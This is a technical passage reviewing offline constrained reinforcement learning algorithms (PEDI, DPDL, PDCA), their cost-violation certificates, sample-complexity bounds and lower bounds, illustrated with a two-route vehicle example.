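J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π*) − ε_K − U and J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + (2/ρ)(ε_K + U)

where

ε_K = C(1+ρ)H√(2/K)

U = 2√2 (1+ρ) Σ_h E_{π*}[ Γ_h(s_h,a_h) + max(Γ^r_h(s_h,a_h), Γ^c_h(s_h,a_h)) ]

and C is a constant. The optimisation error ε_K comes from stopping after K rounds, and more computation makes it as small as we like. U is the total margin along the path of the optimal policy π*, and only better data or tighter margins can reduce it.

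Since ρ is at least 2, the factor (1+ρ)/ρ in the cost bound is at most 1.5. The data's contribution to the violation is therefore at most about 8.5 times the expected total margin on the path of π*, however small the Slater margin is. The reward bound has no such limit, because it grows in proportion to 1+ρ.

The proof first bounds the sum of lost reward and ν times the violation. Because the estimates are pessimistic, this sum is no larger for π̂ than for the average of the K estimates. Over K rounds, the multiplier steps come within ε_K of the best fixed multiplier in hindsight. That leaves the weighted costs in each round. Since π_k has the lowest pessimistic weighted cost, its estimate is at most the estimate for π*. The estimate for π* exceeds its true weighted cost by at most twice the margins on its path, once because ĉ and P̂ may be too high and once because PEDI adds the margin.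 The sum is therefore at most ε_K + U.

π* is the only policy that appears in U because of the comparison in each round. Jin and colleagues split the loss of any such planner into errors along the learned policy's path, errors along the optimal policy's path and an optimisation error. Spurious correlation comes from the first of these. Adding the margins gives those errors a known sign, so they can no longer increase the loss.

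The proof separates the violation from the lost reward by using the fact that, when ν = ρ, a violation of v can increase reward by at most (ν/2)v. Subtracting this gain leaves at least half of the penalty, so (ν/2)v ≤ ε_K + U.

### What the theorem gives when data are thin

Wu and colleagues assume only that the log is compliant, which means that, given the current state and action, each logged cost and next state follow the same probabilities as in the real process, whatever happened earlier in the log. Under this assumption, the people who collected the data may have changed their behaviour in response to earlier episodes, which the usual assumption of independent records rules out.

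Theorem 1 therefore holds for a log with no useful records, but the bound is then too large to be informative. Suppose the vehicle's log holds 10,000 safe trips and none on the short route. The short route's failure rate could then be anything up to 1. The optimal policy takes that route one time in six, so the bound on the violation is about 1.0 even with unlimited rounds, although no policy can violate the limit by more than 0.99. The theorem doesn't assume coverage, but its bound still depends on coverage through the size of U.

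Corollary 1 puts coverage back in to get a rate. It assumes that, for some constant ς, the policy behind each logged episode visits every state-action pair at every step with at least 1/ς of the probability that π* does. With N logged episodes, U is then of the order of

κ(1+ρ)H² √(d|S|/N),

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on ς, where d is the number of features and |S| the size of the state space. This is partial coverage. The rate of 1/√N is the usual one, but the other factors are large. In a finite problem with a separate feature for each triple (s, a, s'), d is |S|²|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and κ grows like √d. Doubling the number of states then multiplies the N that this bound requires by 32.

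*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) mentions a model-based method, apparently PEDI, whose data requirement may grow with the square of the concentrability coefficient. In a finite problem where margins shrink like 1/√m, a linear dependence should be enough, because the expected margin along π*'s path is a sum of terms d*(s,a)/√(Nμ(s,a)), where d* is the distribution of state-action pairs under π*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by √(ς|S||A|/N).

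Theorem 3 gives a lower bound by showing that, for any offline algorithm, there is a linear kernel process and a compliant log on which the lost reward is, on average, at least a constant times a measure of uncertainty along π*'s path. Wu and colleagues conclude that PEDI is near-optimal, up to factors for the horizon, the dimension and the geometry of the target set. These factors can be large, because the lower bound averages the transition uncertainty over next states, while U sums it and multiplies by H. With 1,000 states, this difference alone makes the transition term in U at least 1,000 times as large as the one in the lower bound.

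The lower bound also concerns only the lost reward. It applies to algorithms that ignore the limit, which could earn more than π* wherever the limit reduces the achievable reward. The hard example for such an algorithm must therefore be one where breaking the limit doesn't increase the reward. Theorem 3 doesn't rule out an algorithm that meets the limit exactly by giving up some reward.

### A cost bound that the user can compute

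Nobody can evaluate U for a real problem, because it is an average over the path of a policy that the user doesn't know. Theorem 1 tells us how PEDI behaves as data accumulate, but it gives no figure for the policy in hand. Lemma 1 does. If the margins are valid, then for every round k

J_c(π_k) ≤ J̄_c(π_k),

and the average of the K estimates is at least J_c(π̂). PEDI has already computed every number on the right.

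The proof works backwards from the last step, where ĉ + Γ^c is at least the true cost. Suppose the estimate V_{h+1} is at least the true future cost in every next state. Adding Γ_h covers any error in P̂, and adding Γ^c_h covers any error in ĉ, so the estimate at step h is high enough too. Truncation can't spoil this, since the true cost also stays below H−h+1. (The printed lemma ends by comparing the mixture's estimated violation with that of π*, which is zero. The proof of the theorem needs the comparison with π̂, which follows from the same argument.)

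This bound needs no union bound over rounds, unlike the bounds on fitted Q evaluation. The margins concern P̂ and ĉ, which don't depend on any policy, so one event of probability at least 1−δ covers every policy and every value function. A user can run PEDI with twenty limits and keep the policy with the best certified figures, at the same confidence level. The user can also pick a single component of the mixture, which Le and colleagues' theorem does not allow.

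In the combination lock, PEDI would give "always R" a high estimated cost. Almost no logged attempts get past the seventeenth state, so the margins beyond it are large enough for the estimate to reach its maximum, and the high estimate carries back to the start. PEDI would therefore reject "always R" if the log contained no visit to state 21.

The certificate depends on the quantifier's margins covering the true probabilities. The margins fail to do so if the logged state leaves out something that affects failures, such as the weather on the short route, or if the roads have changed since the data were logged. For linear kernel processes, the true transition probabilities also have to be linear in the chosen features.

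### The two routes with forty short trips

Suppose the safe route has 20 failures in 10,000 logged trips and the short route has none in 40. The true failure rates are still 0.002 and 0.05, the limit is 0.01, and the rewards of 0.6 and 1 are known. A route with a failure rate of 0.05 has no failures in 40 trips about 13% of the time, so such a log is plausible. There are no later steps, and the cost margin is the only margin that matters.

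The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With m trips, the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than √(ln(1/δ')/(2m)) with probability at most δ'. With δ' = 0.025 for each route, both upper bounds hold together with probability at least 95%. The bounds are 0.002 + 0.0136 = 0.0156 for the safe route and 0.215 for the short one.

Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds are computed directly from the distribution of the number of failures. For the short route, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which 40 trips without a failure would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving (1−p)^40 = 0.025 gives p = 0.088. For the safe route, the upper bound is 0.0031, the rate at which 20 or fewer failures in 10,000 trips would have a probability of 2.5%.

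Bernstein-type margins, which depend on the observed variance, fall between these two. For finite problems without constraints, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a version of pessimistic value iteration that uses these margins. The table includes a standard empirical Bernstein bound at the same confidence level.

| Estimate | Safe route | Short route | Share of short trips | True J_c | True J_r |
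|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0.0020 | 0 | 100% | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Hoeffding | 0.0156 | 0.215 | no policy passes | – | – |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0043 | 0.262 | 2.2% | 0.0031 | 0.609 |
| Exact binomial | 0.0031 | 0.088 | 8.1% | 0.0059 | 0.633 |

With the observed frequencies, the vehicle again takes the short route every time. With the Hoeffding bounds, even the safe route is ruled out, because the bound on its failure rate exceeds the limit although the true rate is a fifth of the limit. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it allows for a variance of up to 1/4, while the variance of a failure with probability 0.002 is about 0.002. At the same observed failure rate, the log would have to contain about 29,000 trips on the safe route before the Hoeffding bound fell to 0.01, and far more for a much lower limit.

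PEDI keeps running even when no policy passes. With the Hoeffding bounds, every round has an estimated cost above 0.01, so λ rises to its cap and stays there. Apart from a few early rounds, the mixture contains only the safe route. This is a good policy, but its certificate of about 0.016 doesn't show that it meets the limit. The user has to compare the certificate with τ and treat a failure as a lack of proof rather than as evidence that the policy is unsafe.

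With the exact bounds, taking the short route with probability p has an estimated cost of 0.0031 + 0.085p, which reaches 0.01 at p = 0.081. The multiplier stays near 0.4/0.085 ≈ 4.7, and there are about eleven safe rounds for every short one. The resulting mixture has a true cost of 0.0059 and gets half of the extra reward that the true optimum would earn over the safe route. A user who wants no randomisation can use the "always safe" component, which has a certificate of 0.0031.

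Theorem 1 gives a much weaker guarantee on the same log. With the exact binomial margins, the expected margin along the optimal policy's path is about 0.0156, nearly all from the short route. Multiplying by 4√2(1+1/ρ), about 6.0 here, bounds the violation at 0.093 even with unlimited rounds. "Always short" violates the limit by only 0.04, so this bound rules out no policy. The computed certificate bounds the violation at zero at the same confidence level.

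If we remove the 40 short trips, the upper bound for the short route becomes 1. Oddly, a limit on expected cost still allows a mixture with 0.7% short trips, because the mixture would stay within the limit even if every short trip failed. PEDI would use that allowance only if the short route were already known to have a high reward. If there were no records of the reward either, PEDI would use the worst-case reward and choose the safe route.

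Both types of bound treat the number of trips as fixed in advance. If drivers had abandoned the short route after a bad experience, the count would depend on the failures. The margins would then have to hold for every possible count at once, which would make them somewhat wider.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, also use exact tests, but to test whether the share of unsafe episodes in a selected training set is below a chosen level. For this they label 200 logged episodes as within or over a cost budget. If no selection passes, the procedure certifies none. The certificate covers the training set but not the policy that imitates it. They measure that policy's cost but don't prove a bound on it. Lemma 1 covers the policy itself, but it requires a valid model of the whole process.

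### Certificates over many steps

One-step problems are the easiest case for PEDI's margins, which can become too large to be useful over more steps. For example, a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 8,000 transition probabilities to estimate. With 10,000 records for every state-action pair at every step, or 8 million in all, Hoeffding margins that cover all 8,000 probabilities with 95% confidence are about 0.025 each. Summing these margins over 10 next states and multiplying by H = 20 gives Γ_h ≈ 5 for a single step, although a step can cost at most 1. The estimates reach their maximum allowed value almost immediately, so no policy gets a useful certificate.

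Some of this waste is easy to avoid. If the cost is 1 for an event that can happen only once per episode, the cumulative cost never exceeds 1, so 1 can replace H in both Γ_h and the truncation. This reduces the margin to 0.25 per step, which is still too much over 20 steps.

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) build a tighter certificate of the same type. For each state-action pair, they define a region of plausible transition distributions around the observed one. Their recursion uses the worst distribution in that region instead of an average plus a separate margin for each next state. They bound the probability that an episode's discounted cost exceeds a budget, and the bound holds simultaneously for every policy in their class, including one chosen after seeing the data. If no policy passes, their algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED".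 Their analysis assumes a simulator that supplies the same number of samples for every state-action pair, but a fixed log rarely has equal sample counts.

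## Zero constraint violation in finite problems (2022)

PEDI's theorem and the guarantee of Le and colleagues both allow a policy to exceed the limit by some slack. If we know in advance how large the slack can be, we can remove it by solving the problem for a stricter limit, τ − κ, where κ is at least that large. Chen and colleagues did this for a fixed log in the algorithm Deviation-controlled Primal-Dual Learning (DPDL), which works for finite sets of states and actions.

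Zero constraint violation here means that J_c(π̂) ≤ τ with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the log. Individual accidents can still occur. With a limit of 0.01, a policy that fails about 99 times in 10,000 trips has zero violation.

### What a stricter limit costs

Suppose some policy π_S has a Slater margin of φ, so its cost is at most τ − φ. A mixture that follows π_S with probability κ/φ and the optimal policy π* otherwise has a cost of at most τ − κ. The best policy under the stricter limit is at least as good as this mixture, so tightening the limit reduces the reward by at most

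(κ/φ) · (J_r(π*) − J_r(π_S)).

In the two-route example, the safe route has φ = 0.008. Tightening the limit from 0.01 to 0.009 reduces the share of short trips from 16.7% to 14.6% and the reward by 0.0083. With a smaller margin, the same κ can reduce the reward more, and if κ is larger than φ, there may be no policy that meets the stricter limit.

Chen and colleagues took this idea from *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021), which had adapted it from online convex optimisation. The earlier algorithm needs a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action, and its guarantee applies to the average cost over runs. An algorithm whose policies cost 0.005 in half its runs and 0.014 in the other half would satisfy such a guarantee for τ = 0.01. Bai and colleagues also simulated a queue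 with room for five customers. With the stricter limits, both constraint values, averaged over 200 runs, met the original limits, and the reward was about the same as before.

### Learning from one record at a time

DPDL starts from the linear program over occupancy measures d, which has one flow equation per state and one limit for each of the m costs. It attaches a multiplier V(s) to each flow equation and a multiplier λ_i to each cost. In the notation used here, the Lagrangian is

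L(V, λ, d) = E[V(s_0)] + 1/(1−γ) · Σ d(s,a) [ r(s,a) + λ·z(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s) ]

where z_i(s,a) = (1−γ)(τ_i − κ) − c_i(s,a) is one step's share of the stricter limit minus the cost of that step. V(s) works as a price on time spent in state s. If d assigns more time to s than the starting distribution and the transitions can supply, V(s) rises and makes s less attractive.

The transition probabilities are unknown, but the sum over pairs is also an average over the log in which each record has the weight d(s,a)/μ(s,a). A single record therefore gives an unbiased estimate of how L changes with V, λ and d. At each step, DPDL takes a new record (s, a, r, c, s') and a starting state s_0, and makes three updates:

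- It raises V(s) and lowers V(s'), both in proportion to the record's weight, and lowers V(s_0).
- It multiplies λ_i by a factor above 1 if the i-th cost was more than the step's share of the limit, and by a factor below 1 if it was less.
- It multiplies d(s,a) by a factor that increases with r + λ·z + γV(s') − V(s).

This is stochastic mirror descent-ascent. It moves down in V and λ and up in d, and "mirror" refers to the use of multiplicative updates for λ and d. After each step, the algorithm moves any value that has left its permitted range back into it. (The formula for the third update in Chen and colleagues has V(s) and V(s') the wrong way round. Their Lagrangian has them in the right order.)

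After T steps, DPDL averages the occupancy measures and converts the average into a policy by dividing each state-action pair's share by the total share of its state. Averaging has the same effect on cost as mixing policies, so DPDL can return one ordinary policy, whereas PEDI returns a mixture policy. The conversion requires a table of all state-action pairs, so large state spaces need another way to extract a policy. DPDL uses a new record at every step, which avoids the gap in the proof of Le and colleagues, whose successive regressions all use the same data.

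### The cap on departures from the log

DPDL doesn't add a pessimistic margin to its estimates. Instead, it restricts d to occupancy measures that stay close to the data distribution, using two caps:

d(s,a) ≤ ψ μ(s,a) for every pair, and Σ d(s,a)/μ(s,a) ≤ qψ

where the user chooses ψ, and q is the smaller of |S||A| and |S|+m.

The first cap limits how much the policy can rely on a few lucky records. If the log of 1,000 trips contains 50 short ones and none of them failed, a learner that estimates cost from the observed frequencies alone can choose a policy with a true cost of 0.05. With ψ = 4, short trips can make up at most 4 × 0.05 = 20% of the total, which gives a cost of 0.0116, only 0.0016 over the limit. The cap also rules out any pair that never occurs under μ.

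The second cap relies on some optimal policy needing at most m more actions than a policy without randomisation, so that its occupancy measure has at most |S|+m positive entries. If the ratio for each of these entries is at most ψ, the ratios sum to at most (|S|+m)ψ, and the cap doesn't exclude that policy. The cap is useful because the variance of the updates to d grows with this sum. In a problem with 10 states, 1,000 actions and one constraint, q is 11 instead of 10,000, and the amount of data required falls in proportion.

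The algorithm also has to estimate μ. It sets aside some of the records and uses each pair's frequency in them as the estimate, raised to a small floor if it falls below it. Without the floor, a pair with almost no records could receive an enormous weight. The floor makes the estimates for rare pairs wrong, but the second cap keeps the total occupancy of those pairs negligible.

### The guarantee in Theorem 4.1

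Chen and colleagues measure the Slater margin per step, which makes it φ̄ = (1−γ)φ in the notation used here. They define C* as the smallest ψ for which some optimal policy satisfies both caps. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that records are independent, that ψ ≥ C* and that κ = 5φ̄ε. If the number of records n is at least of the order of

qψ · log(ψ|S||A|m/δ) / (φ̄² (1−γ)⁴ ε²),

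then, with probability at least 1−δ,

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ for every cost, and J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π*) − 11ε.

The theorem gives the reward loss as O(ε), and the constant 11 comes from Chen and colleagues' proof. About 10ε of the 11ε comes from tightening the limit. The required n grows linearly with the coverage coefficient and, when constraints are few, with the number of states. This growth is much slower than in PEDI's bound. Extra constraints increase n through q and the logarithm. Halving the Slater margin quadruples n, which matters for rare events because the margin cannot exceed the limit.

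The stricter limit removes all of the violation because the policy exceeds it by less than κ, the amount by which it was tightened. DPDL caps the sum of the multipliers at 8/φ̄, which is at least twice what the optimal multipliers can add up to. As in the earlier analysis of Le and colleagues' algorithm, this cap ensures that a policy that is nearly optimal for the Lagrangian cannot break its limits by much. Here it exceeds the stricter limit by at most φ̄/4 times the total reward error of 11ε, or about 2.7φ̄ε. Since κ is 5φ̄ε, the cost is at least about 2.3φ̄ε below τ.

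The theorem also requires the user to know a valid lower bound on φ̄, because κ and the range of the multipliers depend on it. In addition, the policy with room to spare must satisfy the caps with ψ = C*, so the log has to cover both an optimal policy and a clearly safe one. The two-route example easily meets this second requirement because 95% of the trips use the safe route, but a hospital's log might not if nearly every past treatment was risky.

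The constants are far too large for practical use. If the two routes are treated as a one-step problem with γ = 0, ψ = 3.3, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 3 × 10^18 trips just to estimate μ, although PEDI could certify a useful mixture from 10,040 trips. Theorem 4.1 sets n before the log is seen, and n must be large enough for every problem of the same size, while PEDI's certificate uses the failures in the log.

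### A lower bound for any algorithm

Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the data required. For any learning algorithm and any n, there is a problem with coverage coefficient at most C in which the average loss of reward is at least of the order of √(qC/((1−γ)³n)), capped at the maximum possible loss, or the violations, summed over all constraints, are at least a constant on average. An algorithm that reliably meets its limits therefore needs n to be at least of the order of qC*/((1−γ)³ε²).

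The hard problem consists of many copies of one decision. Each copy has a neutral action e and K pairs of actions a_i and b_i. Every action leads to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward −1. Action e leads to each state with equal probability, and b_i is slightly less likely than e to lead to the good state. Action a_i is either slightly more or slightly less likely than e to lead to the good state, and the learner doesn't know which. The constraints require the policy to take a_i no more often than b_i, and to take b_i with probability at most 1/(4K).

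Using a good a_i therefore means taking b_i just as often. The pair is worth taking because a good a_i gains twice as much as b_i loses. Since no single pair can have a large share, the optimal policy has to spread over all the pairs with a good a_i. The log contains few records of each pair, and the learner has to judge every pair separately. If the differences are small enough for the given n, the learner can't tell from the log which a_i are good, and each wrong judgement loses reward or breaks a constraint.

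The corresponding lower bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues for problems without constraints has |S| in place of q. With 100 states, the constrained bound is 1% higher for one constraint and, if there are enough actions, 11 times as high for 1,000 constraints.

Chen and colleagues call DPDL near-optimal because the sample size it requires exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of 1/(1−γ), up to logarithms. This comparison treats the Slater margin φ̄ as a constant, and their abstract omits it from the sample size. Their appendix sketches a version of the hard problem with a large margin, so the comparison is fair in that case. For small margins, the upper bound has an extra factor of 1/φ̄², and Theorem 5.1 doesn't establish whether any algorithm could avoid it.

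### Why zero violation needs a margin

Theorem 5.2 covers problems where no policy satisfies the constraint with slack. For every algorithm and every n, there is a problem with a single constraint in which the average violation is at least on the order of √(SC/((1−γ)³n)), again capped at the maximum possible violation, where S is the number of states. The violation can shrink with more data, but no algorithm can guarantee zero violation in every such problem, however much data it has.

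The construction has no reward, so the only task is to meet the limit. Each decision state has two actions. The first keeps the expected cost exactly at the limit, and the second makes it slightly higher. A policy therefore meets the limit only if it takes the first action with probability 1 in every decision state. The difference between the actions is again too small to detect from the log.

Suppose two routes fail with probabilities 0.0020 and 0.0021, and the limit is 0.0020. If the learner picks the route with fewer observed failures, it needs about 1.1 million logged trips on each route to pick the safer one 95% of the time. A difference ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many trips. Enough data will distinguish any fixed pair of routes, but no single n is enough for all pairs. A margin solves this problem because the learner can then choose a policy that stays below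 the limit even if its estimates are slightly wrong.

### Guessing the coverage coefficient

Users rarely know C*, which depends on the optimal policy they are trying to find. If ψ is larger than C*, the guarantee holds but n grows in proportion to ψ. If ψ is too small, the caps exclude every optimal policy, and the best policy that meets both the limits and the caps earns less reward than π* by some amount g. According to Remark 4.2, DPDL then comes within O(ε) of that policy's reward, but may violate a limit by up to g.

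The limit may be exceeded because DPDL enforces the flow equations only through bounded multipliers. When the caps exclude π*, breaking those equations slightly can be advantageous, and the resulting d is not the occupancy measure of any policy. The possible violation of the limit is smaller than the remark implies, since the proof by Chen and colleagues bounds it by gφ̄/4. With ψ = 2 on the two routes, short trips can make up at most 10%, and g is 0.027. The remark would allow a violation of 0.027, nearly three times the limit, while the proof allows only about 0.00005.

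An adaptive version of the algorithm searches for ψ by doubling. It runs DPDL with an initial guess, then uses new records to check whether d nearly satisfies the flow equations and whether its estimated cost is close enough to the stricter limit. If either check fails, ψ was below C* with high probability, and the algorithm doubles it. If both succeed, the algorithm estimates the policy's reward and doubles ψ anyway to see whether the reward improves. It stops when two consecutive policies pass both checks and the second's estimated reward is hardly higher than the first's.

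This stopping rule works because the best reward under the caps is a concave function of ψ that stops increasing at ψ = C*. A small gain from doubling ψ therefore limits how much reward further doublings could add. In the two-route example, the best rewards are 0.62, 0.64, 0.667 and 0.667 for ψ = 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the algorithm stops at 8 if ε is small enough. Since C* is 3.3, this final value is within the 4C* that the proof allows but above the 2C* stated in the last part of Theorem 6.2. The 2C* bound appears to be a mistake.

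If the target accuracy ε is larger, the search can stop too early. With the constants in Chen and colleagues' appendix, the algorithm treats an estimated gain of up to about 33ε as small. At ε = 0.001, that would include the step from 0.62 to 0.64, and the algorithm could return a policy that earns 0.027 less than the optimum. This is consistent with Theorem 6.2, whose bound on the loss of reward is proportional to C*/ψ. How small ε must be to prevent this depends on the problem, and the user doesn't know the required value.

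Stopping early doesn't make the policy unsafe. When a policy passes the test, the proof that J_c(π̂) ≤ τ uses only the new records and the earlier estimate of μ. The user's values of ψ and φ̄ set the thresholds and the number of records, but this part of the proof would still work if the log covered no optimal policy or if the true margin were smaller. A pass is therefore a certificate for the policy in hand, as in PEDI. (The printed test bounds the absolute difference between the estimated cost and the stricter limit, which would also reject policies far below the limit. The proof considers only costs above it.)

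### One long trajectory

Theorem 4.6 extends the guarantee from independent records to a log of a single trajectory from one logging policy. Consecutive records in such a log are correlated, so an update based on the latest record is biased. The proof compares each record with the algorithm's values from enough steps earlier that the two are nearly independent. The number of steps needed depends on the mixing time t_mix, which is how many steps the distribution of states takes to get close to its long-run average from any starting point.

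The required n grows by a factor of t_mix², ignoring logarithmic factors. With a mixing time of 20 steps, that is 400 times as much data. A user who has a good upper estimate of t_mix can choose a smaller step size, which reduces the factor to roughly t_mix once the log is long enough. The theorem also assumes that the process can return to every state from every other. A log that ends with a crash doesn't satisfy this assumption unless the vehicle restarts and the log continues.

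## Primal-dual methods with learned critics (2023–2024)

PEDI and DPDL need either a table of states or transition probabilities that are linear in known features. Neither suits camera images or detailed patient records, where users usually learn value functions with a neural network or another general function class. Le and colleagues' algorithm accepts such classes, but its guarantee assumes Bellman completeness. Two algorithms from 2023 and 2024 instead assume realizability, which is milder because it only requires the class to contain the true value functions. However, they need a further assumption to replace completeness.

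### Why coverage and realizability are not enough

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, conjectured that full coverage and realizability together are not enough for offline learning with a reasonable amount of data. The conjecture looked less certain after Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, found an algorithm that needs only realizability under a stronger form of coverage. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) then proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

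The proof uses a problem with only one real decision. The problem is described in terms of rewards, but the same numbers can be costs. Action 1 has a known cost of 3/8. Action 2 leads to an intermediate state drawn at random from a hidden subset of a huge number of such states. Each state in the subset leads with probability α to a state X, which has a cost of 1, and otherwise to a state Y, which has no cost. No policy can reach the intermediate states outside the subset, but the log includes them. These other states lead with probability β to a state Z and otherwise to Y. Z has a cost of α/β, so every intermediate state has the same expected cost, α. The log never includes the cost of Z.

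The learner has to distinguish two cases:

| | Share of states in the subset | α | β | Logged moves to X, Y, Z | Cost of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Case 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/2 |

The function class contains two functions, the true cost function for each case. Suppose that case 1 holds and the learner tests the function for case 2, which assigns 1/2 to the intermediate states, 1 to X and Z, and 0 to Y. The average value of the next state is 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2, which matches the value this function assigns to the intermediate states. The correct function passes the same test, since 1/8 + (3/8)(1/3) = 1/4. With enough data, fitted Q evaluation would return whichever of the two functions it started from.

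The learner can detect the wrong function only by looking at the hidden subset alone, where the average value of the next state is 1/4 instead of 1/2. About one record in 16 shows where action 2 led and so identifies a member of the subset, but the learner also needs a record of what happened after that state. With a million intermediate states, a log of 1,000 records has only about a 3% chance of containing both kinds of record for the same state. It has about a 12% chance of containing two records of what followed the same intermediate state, which would also provide a little evidence.

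Foster and colleagues prove that, even with good coverage, the number of records any algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of states. The coverage coefficient in their example is at most 16 for every policy. Bellman completeness would rule the example out. In case 1, the backup of the wrong function is 1/4 inside the subset and 3/4 outside it, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible subset.

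They also extend the result to evaluating a single policy, which is the version that matters for constraints. With a limit of 0.3, action 2 is acceptable in case 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.2 in case 2, but the learner can't tell from a log of moderate size which case it is in. If only a fraction ε of episodes reaches the decision, the learner needs 1/ε times as many records.

Foster and colleagues' second theorem covers the more realistic case in which policies generated the log, so it contains only states that some policy can reach. The construction replaces Z with further layers of hidden subsets, so that policies can reach Z but almost never do. The number of records must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

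### Learning a critic from weighted averages

*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) introduces PDCA, which avoids this obstacle by using a second function class, W. W contains candidates for the density ratio w^π(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a). Weighting by this ratio turns an average over the log into an average over the state-action pairs that π visits. In the hidden-subset example, the ratio for action 2 is zero on every intermediate state outside the subset, so the weighted average exposes the wrong function.

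PDCA learns critics, which are functions that predict the future reward or cost of a policy from each state and action. For a policy π and a candidate critic f for the cost, define

err(π, f) = max over w in W of | average of w(s,a) · [f(s,a) − c(s,a) − γf(s',π)] |

adv(π, f) = average of f(s,π) − f(s,a)

where the averages run over the log, and f(s,π) is the mean of f over the actions that π takes in s. The definitions for reward use r in place of c. The first quantity measures how badly f contradicts the log, and the second measures how much higher f rates the actions of π than the logged ones.

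The reward critic minimises 2·err + adv. Among functions that roughly agree with the log, it therefore favours the one that makes π look worst compared with the policy that generated the log. The cost critic minimises 2·err − adv, which makes π look as expensive as possible. (The printed algorithm has a plus sign in the cost critic, but the definition in the text, the practical version and the proof all have the minus sign.)

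The average in err is an unbiased estimate of how far f is from its own backup, since the randomness of the next state averages out. A squared error would also include the variance of f at the next state, so using it could lead to rejecting the true function. Fitted Q evaluation avoids this problem by holding the targets fixed in each regression, but this step requires completeness.

The theorem needs W to contain the ratio of only one policy, an optimal one, and Hong and colleagues call this a mild requirement. The approach's weakness is that the user has to choose W without knowing that ratio, and the amount of data required grows with log|W|. In the hidden-subset example with a million states, a class with one ratio for every possible subset has log|W| ≈ 690,000.

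In their experiments, Hong and colleagues let W contain every function between zero and a constant, which gives the maximum in closed form. This class includes every ratio below the constant, but it also includes functions that put all their weight on records whose next states were unusual by chance, so the theorem's error bound no longer applies. PDCA still outperformed Le and colleagues' algorithm on random problems with 10 states and 5 actions.

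### The policy player and the multiplier player

Each round of PDCA fits the critics f_k and g_k for the current policy π_k, updates the multiplier, and then updates the policy. The policy player can use the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential factor:

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(η[f_k(s,a) − λ_k g_k(s,a)])

This is a no-regret method. Over K rounds, its average shortfall against any fixed policy tends to zero, whatever sequence of multipliers it faces.

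The multiplier player chooses after seeing π_k, so it can play the best response. With one cost constraint, λ_k is the upper bound B if the estimated cost of π_k exceeds τ, and zero otherwise. Le and colleagues instead updated the multiplier gradually and used the best-response policy at each step.

In the two-route example, PDCA caps λ at B = 1 + 1/0.008 = 126. If the estimates are exact and η is small, the share of short trips rises slowly while λ is zero and drops faster when λ is 126. The share settles near one in six, with λ at 126 in about 6.6% of rounds, so the average multiplier is again 8.3. The policy from a single round of PDCA can therefore be close to optimal, whereas Le and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two pure choices. PDCA still returns a mixture of all the rounds because the theorem covers only the mixture.

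The pessimistic critics work because of an identity for the difference between two policies. Let π be the policy we want to compete with, Q the true reward function of π_k, and Tf the one-step backup of f under π_k. Then (1−γ)(J_r(π) − J_r(π_k)) equals

E_μ[f − Tf] + E_π[Tf − f] + E_π[f(s,π) − f(s,π_k)] + adv(π_k,f) − adv(π_k,Q).

Each of the first two terms is at most err(π_k,f), provided that W contains w^π and the constant 1. The critic minimises 2·err + adv, and the true Q has an err of zero apart from sampling error. These two terms and the difference in adv therefore sum to at most the sampling error. The policy player's no-regret property controls the remaining third term.

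This argument does not use the ratio of π_k, so the log has to cover only π. If π_k visits states that the log misses, its critic may be very inaccurate, but only in the direction that makes π_k look worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to the comparison of costs between π_k and π.

### What PDCA guarantees

Hong and colleagues measure coverage by C_2, the square root of the average of w^π(s,a)² over the log. C_2 must be bounded for every candidate policy. C_2² never exceeds the concentrability coefficient C^π and can be much smaller. For the log of 1,000 trips, C_2² is 1.3 and C^π is 3.3 for the optimal mixture, but both are 20 for "always short".

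The user has to know φ̄, the Slater margin per step. Suppose that the cost and reward functions of every candidate policy are in the function class F, and that W contains the ratio of an optimal policy. With m costs and a large enough K, Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + O(ε) for every cost, and J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π*) − O(ε)

if n is at least of the order of

C_2² log(m|F||Π||W|/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ φ̄² ε²)

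where Π is the class of candidate policies. This is the usual 1/√n rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the bound improves on Le and colleagues' by a factor of 1/(1−γ)⁶, which is 64 million for γ = 0.95.

The proof gives a tighter bound on cost than the stated one. If the loss of reward is at most ξ, the violation is at most ξ/(B − λ*), where λ* is the optimal multiplier. On the two routes, this limit is ξ/118. A user who mainly wants to keep the violation below 0.001 can therefore accept a bound of 0.118 on the loss of reward instead of 0.001, which reduces the required n by a factor of roughly 14,000.

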